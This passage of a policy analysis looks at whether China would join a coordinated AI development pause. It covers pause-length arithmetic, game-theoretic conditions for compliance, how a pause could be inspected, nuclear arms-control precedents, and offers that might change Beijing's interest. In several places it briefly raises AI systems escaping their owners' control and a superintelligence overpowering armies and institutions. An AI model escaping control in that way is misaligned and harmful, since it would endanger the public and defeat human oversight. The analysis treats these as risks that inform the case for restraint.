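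Gao's remarks come closest to refusing any slowdown, but even he made an exception for systems that escape their design. Guo's statement favours development without ruling out limits on it. Xinhua's July commentary, which denied that control means shackles, takes a similar position to Gao's but predates the American proposals. These statements suggest that Chinese officials and their advisers see little need to slow down. They are not a formal refusal, because Beijing had received no formal proposal.

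The evidence that Beijing objected to American terms is much stronger. Guo linked the calls to confrontation and vicious competition, Wang rejected unilateral advantage, and Gong disliked the idea of a few chief executives deciding for everyone. Beijing's conduct also fits this reading. It dismissed a plan that put China last among the participants, and within two weeks accepted a dialogue and an incident channel in which the two governments were equals. But this acceptance is weak evidence, because a dialogue required Beijing to give up almost nothing, and a government that opposed every kind of slowdown would have accepted it too.

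It is plausible that Beijing objected to slowing down while it was behind, but this is mostly an inference. Amodei's promise to preserve the American lead and the chip restrictions of 16 November both gave it reason to object. Such an objection would also fit the fear of falling further behind that Sheehan described. Yet no Chinese official seems to have said in public that China would slow down once it had caught up. Officials could hardly have said so without admitting that China was losing, at a time when state media were telling readers that Washington was the worried side.

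If the United States offered to negotiate a shared ceiling on capability with China and to let China inspect American laboratories, Beijing's response would help show which of these explanations is right. The offer would remove most of the grounds for objecting to American terms or to slowing down while behind, so a refusal would be strong evidence that Beijing opposes slowing down as such. Trump is due to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but his administration has shown no interest in making that offer.

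## How long a pause could last, given what is known of China

By early December 2026 nobody had formally offered Beijing a coordinated slowdown, so an American pause that began soon would be unilateral. Its length would depend on the size of the American lead and on what Chinese developers did in the meantime. A simple model can show how many months a pause could last under different beliefs about China, though its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

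### The arithmetic of stopping alone

Let L be the American lead in months and M the smallest lead that Washington will accept. Let r be the pace of Chinese developers during the pause, relative to their usual pace. In a pause of T months they make rT months of their usual progress, which leaves a lead of L − rT. The pause has to end when the lead falls to M, so it can last at most (L − M)/r months.

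In the table, M is two months and the lead is either 3.5 or seven months. Public models suggest a lead of about 3.5 months. The longer figure adds another 3.5 months to allow for models that American companies have built but not released.

| Chinese pace (r) | Longest pause, L = 7 | Longest pause, L = 3.5 | Who would expect this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 3 months | Someone who thinks China mostly follows, and would have less to copy |
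| 1 | 5 months | 1.5 months | Someone who thinks Chinese companies would carry on as before |
| 1.5 | 3.3 months | 1 month | Someone who thinks Beijing would seize the chance to race |

Halving the lead shortens the pause by 70 percent, because the same M is subtracted from a smaller lead. Uncertainty about unreleased American models therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about Chinese intentions.

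None of these pauses lasts the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger. Even with a seven-month lead, a one-year pause would work only if Chinese developers slowed to about two-fifths of their usual pace. But if every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the lead would stay above two months in five of the table's six cases.

M is a political choice, and some Americans choose a value that rules out a pause. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of perhaps two years before using any of it. Amodei promised to preserve the American lead, which, taken literally, makes M equal to L. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China therefore limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves.

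Slowing down uses up the lead less quickly than stopping. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, the five-month pause in the table would become a ten-month slowdown.

### Which China goes with which pace

The first of the four Western readings of China, that it will race whatever others do, implies an r above 1. Beijing would treat an American pause as an opening and put its chips and money behind one or two developers. Pooling chips might well speed those developers up, but China's total chip supply would still limit them. Sustaining an r of 1.5 for more than a few months would probably also require imported or smuggled hardware.

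People who see China as a fast follower should expect an r below 1, because followers learn from leaders, and a leader that stops advancing produces fewer new ideas for them to use. Lawfare gives the American example of Google, which in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was then overtaken by OpenAI using it. Chinese government policy is not a good reason to expect a low r. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, but DeepSeek is, and an American pause would give it no reason to stop.

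If the idea of a race is largely Western, r should depend on American behaviour. It might stay near 1 if the pause came with friendlier policies, and rise if Chinese leaders suspected a trick. A shared fear of losing control would push r below 1 only once Beijing acted on it by ordering companies to slow down, and no published rule yet limits training. For planning, this reading also gives an r of about 1.

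Intent therefore explains only part of r. Chips and copying explain much of the rest, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both. In this model, the follower advances through its own research and through "diffusion", which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. As the gap closes, diffusion adds less and the follower slows down. The last column below shows the average r that each case implies, calculated as the six-month lead divided by the catch-up time.

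| Share of the follower's initial progress due to diffusion | Months to catch a leader that stops six months ahead | Implied average r |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 0.66 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 0.79 |
| None | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 1.36 |

The follower makes the same effort in every row, yet r nearly triples. Gan calculated the 81 percent rather than measuring Chinese copying. It is the amount of diffusion that would make the six-month lead consistent with the 12-month catch-up time, both of which come from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit.

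Diffusion also makes the simple formula overstate how long a leader can pause and still keep a margin. With a six-month lead, a margin M of two months and an average r of 0.5, the formula gives eight months. But the follower moves fastest at the start, so under Gan's simplified equation the lead falls to two months after about 5.7 months.

### What the formula leaves out

Theft could end a pause suddenly. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best unreleased American model, L would fall to about zero whatever the value of r. A pause might help the spies, since a company that stops training leaves its most valuable model in place for months. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and that the strictest security could drive away the researchers a project needs.

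Open weights would keep r up as well, since anyone could go on improving the models already published.

Seven months is also an average over many skills, and the lead in any one of them may be much longer or may not exist. A government that cares most about hacking should measure L on hacking. Some months also bring more progress than others. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that models can complete grows about 2.6 times in five months, so a rival that kept up that pace during a five-month pause would gain a great deal.

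The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts, which the formula does not cover. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a leading company that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing. A pause at the start of a rapid takeoff adds 0.028 to the cumulative risk, because the company is still running a somewhat dangerous model, but avoids 0.201 later. A pause that begins about 13 months in has no net benefit, and later pauses increase the risk. Unused computing power could also make progress very fast once the pause ends.

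In Gan's simulations, a 12-month unilateral pause spent on safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 percent. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, and its main advantage is that it can last longer. With a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from both projects, but 79 percent if the follower's project stays dangerous after the leader finishes. Because this one assumption changes the result so much, the comparison between pauses is more reliable than any single percentage.

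### When an agreement beats racing

Let B be what a country gains by complying with an agreement instead of racing if the other side also complies. Let C be what it loses by complying if the other side cheats, and let q be the chance that the other side complies. Complying is then worth qB − (1 − q)C more than racing, so it is the better choice when q exceeds C/(B + C).

A government needs to trust its rival less if it can detect cheating quickly. With B at 4 and C at 6, q, the chance that the rival complies, must exceed 0.6. If each month of undetected cheating adds one unit to C, a C of 6 means the cheating goes undetected for six months. If inspectors could find it within two months, C would fall to 2 and q would only have to exceed one third.

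Beijing faces the same test about Washington, and its values for B and C probably favor a pause less. Its B may be smaller, because officials such as Chen Yixin mostly fear AI in foreign hands. Its C may be larger, because a secret American advance would add to an existing lead. If B were 2 and C were 6, Beijing would need to be 75 percent sure that Washington would comply. It has reason to doubt that, since Washington left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

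The published models disagree even on whether B is positive. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is. They start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. The race would therefore be what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which a government that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

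In Katzke and Futerman's example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the country that held back gets nothing. (Their table swaps these last two payoffs, which contradicts their argument.) B is therefore 8 (10 minus 2) and C is 1 (1 minus 0), so a one-in-nine chance of compliance is enough to justify restraint.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma instead. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 and racing alone is worth 3.2, so B is −0.7 and no amount of trust would be enough without monitoring. Both sets of payoffs are invented. The answer depends on whether a government would rather be the only one with superintelligence or have nobody build it. Chen's essay points towards Gan's answer, while the warning about human survival in *Qiushi* points towards Katzke and Futerman's. Much therefore depends on which of these fears Xi shares, which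 isn't clear from his speeches.

Monitoring can make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, a government gains nothing on average by cheating if there is a 32 percent chance that the other side will catch it in time and resume development. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the likely gains and losses, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

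### Why being close cuts both ways

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why a close race is dangerous. In its model, teams differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team builds the first powerful AI. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader's safety level equals its skill advantage over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With an advantage of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and halving the enmity raises that to two-fifths.

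Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk of disaster. In this model, with two teams, maximum enmity and skill that varies between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67 percent if everybody does. American companies can judge very accurately from Chinese open weights how close their rivals are, which in the model would lead the Americans to cut corners. But the model's teams can't agree to stop, so the result is a reason to be careful about publicising how close the competitors in a race are, and has little bearing on whether inspectors should check a pause.

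*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which countries can pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and calculates how bad a catastrophe must seem, relative to the value of winning safely, before each side would pause. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both sides behave alike, and the loser gets nothing, its formulas imply that the leader would pause, even against a racing rival, once catastrophe seemed about as bad as winning safely is good. The follower would pause too only if catastrophe seemed about 3.7 times as bad as winning safely is good. Both figures use the lower of the two levels of uncertainty plotted in the paper. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "Subversion". American critics of a unilateral pause expect China to race in this way.

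If the two countries were level in AI, each would pause if the other did, provided it saw catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. China might therefore be more willing to join a pause after catching up than while still behind, as long as its leaders feared catastrophe enough. If both sides feared it less, drawing level would lead to a race.

A small gap between the two sides also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Gan's central point is that both sides keep installing chips during a pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up sooner. If the follower began cheating at the start of the agreement, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. It would need 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 if it began after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the agreement but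 too slow a year later.

In the main example, each side would find the necessary monitoring worth its cost for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These durations depend on invented payoffs, but the shortening of the response time doesn't. That shortening is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040. The plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), includes a five-year pause.

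### What China did about nuclear weapons

China carried out its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. Sceptics fairly conclude that Beijing accepts a limit only when it no longer needs the activity. But China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so Beijing also accepted a lasting disadvantage in test data. It seems to have wanted enough testing rather than parity with the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

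China has refused to join negotiated cuts in warheads. It has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind those of Russia and the United States for it to take part, according to the Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). Outside estimates for 2025 put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American military stockpile at about 3,700. When Trump pressed for three-way talks in autumn 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington said consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, in particular by respecting China's key interests, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. By December the three countries were due to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). Such talks usually cover measures such as hotlines and launch notifications, which don't require any country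 to give up weapons.

In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November. A dispute over Taiwan could interrupt AI inspections in the same way, when each side most needed them. Some nuclear diplomacy continued, though, and Xi and Biden made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after the suspension.

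If Beijing treated AI the same way, it would readily accept hotlines but refuse a limit that kept it behind. It might agree to a ceiling once it had reached a level it considered sufficient.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

For decades, China has objected to nuclear limits while it is behind the United States, whose warhead stockpile is about six times as large. China is only months behind in AI, so a similar objection to AI limits could lapse within a year or two.

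A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, because a few surviving warheads would do unbearable damage. Nobody knows whether a weaker AI could similarly deter a stronger one. If it can't, Beijing could not rely on a weaker AI as it could on a smaller arsenal, and the nuclear test ban would be a much less useful precedent.

However, an AI model, unlike a nuclear warhead, could escape its owner's control. Fear of that gives Beijing a reason for restraint that it never had with nuclear weapons.

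Cheating on a pause would also be harder to detect than a secret nuclear test, because seismometers can pick up an underground explosion from another continent, while a training run has no such signature. Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists who found that arms control is rare because the monitoring that proves compliance may also expose military secrets. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian products and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy, and general AI meets neither condition.

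Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres in the world. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. This matters for China because its chips are already scattered over many smaller sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, after which counting chips would prove little.

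### What inspectors would want from the PLA and the MSS

Serious verification is intrusive. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, for example, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Rivals can accept this kind of intrusion. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors onto each other's missile sites in 1987. China already accepts international inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civilian nuclear facilities.

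Military data centres are the hardest part of a pause to verify. If the PLA were exempt, a company could cheat by moving its chips onto a base. Washington might still be tempted to exempt it, because the chips in published PLA tenders could not train a frontier model. Inspectors would need at least a count of the chips at any military site with enough power and cooling for a large training run. Satellite images could help them choose the sites but can't show what the chips are doing.

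The PLA would have good reasons to object to a chip count. It would reveal how much computing the PLA has for codebreaking or weapons design, and perhaps which banned Nvidia products it has obtained. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, since it lets the host of a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. But no country has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work at a site the host badly wanted to hide.

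A pause would require the MSS to act against its purpose. The ministry would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres it is meant to protect from foreigners. It would no doubt suspect some of them of being spies, and it might be right. It would also have to stop stealing American models, because stealing a rival's weights would not be consistent with a pause. Katzke and Futerman also suggest using whistleblowers. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run would risk prosecution for espionage, so Beijing would have to write an exemption into law and persuade engineers to trust it.

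The ministry would also gain by becoming one of Beijing's main sources on whether American companies were complying, and thus on the value of q. Because its job involves distrusting Washington, it would probably estimate q to be low. American officials would have the same problem with their own agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation.

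Beijing itself might not know whether every data centre was complying with a pause. During the 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials who are proud of their city's AI company could similarly hide what its data centre is doing. Central inspectors and the Party committees inside companies would make an agreement more reliable than provincial reports alone would.

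### What might change Beijing's interest

The most obvious offer to China is access to chips. The News International reports that some analysts already see American export controls as a slowdown imposed on China alone, so Beijing could fairly ask the United States to ease them in return for a limit on training. Many Chinese planners would probably welcome this exchange, since AI Plus depends more on plentiful chips than on a better frontier model.

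The same chips would make cheating easier. In Gan's model, deterring a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring once the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Chips raise both Beijing's B and Washington's C. Anthropic opposes helping China catch up at all, and McFaul and Bresnick would expect some of the benefit to reach the PLA. Trump has also given away part of the offer by allowing H200 sales without asking for any limit on development.

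Sharing safety research would be less risky. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same amount of it, and inspectors verify this, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. This is because peace becomes more valuable to both sides, while a country that cheats catches up no faster. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed. However, such research is hard to separate from work that also makes models more capable.

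Equal treatment, with a shared ceiling and inspections on both sides, would cost Washington little money, but Washington would find it humbling. American companies would resist because their unreleased models are their most valuable secrets. Without inspections, though, Beijing would have to take American compliance on trust.

Smaller offers could reduce resistance in the security services. An agreement could let the PLA keep adapting existing models, which would cover most of what it is known to buy. For the MSS, the two governments could promise to tell each other about dangerous software flaws before releasing a model that can find them. The ministry might not want this as much as Chen's essay implies, since its own hackers use such flaws.

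If Washington did offer chips, it could allow sales only to data centres whose operators could prove to outsiders what the machines had been doing. IFP proposes building a fully verifiable centre of this kind. Washington could release the chips in instalments, each after a clean inspection, but those already delivered would still be in China if the agreement collapsed. Renting out computing power in data centres abroad would be safer, because the owner can cut it off, but the American rules of 16 November restrict that too.
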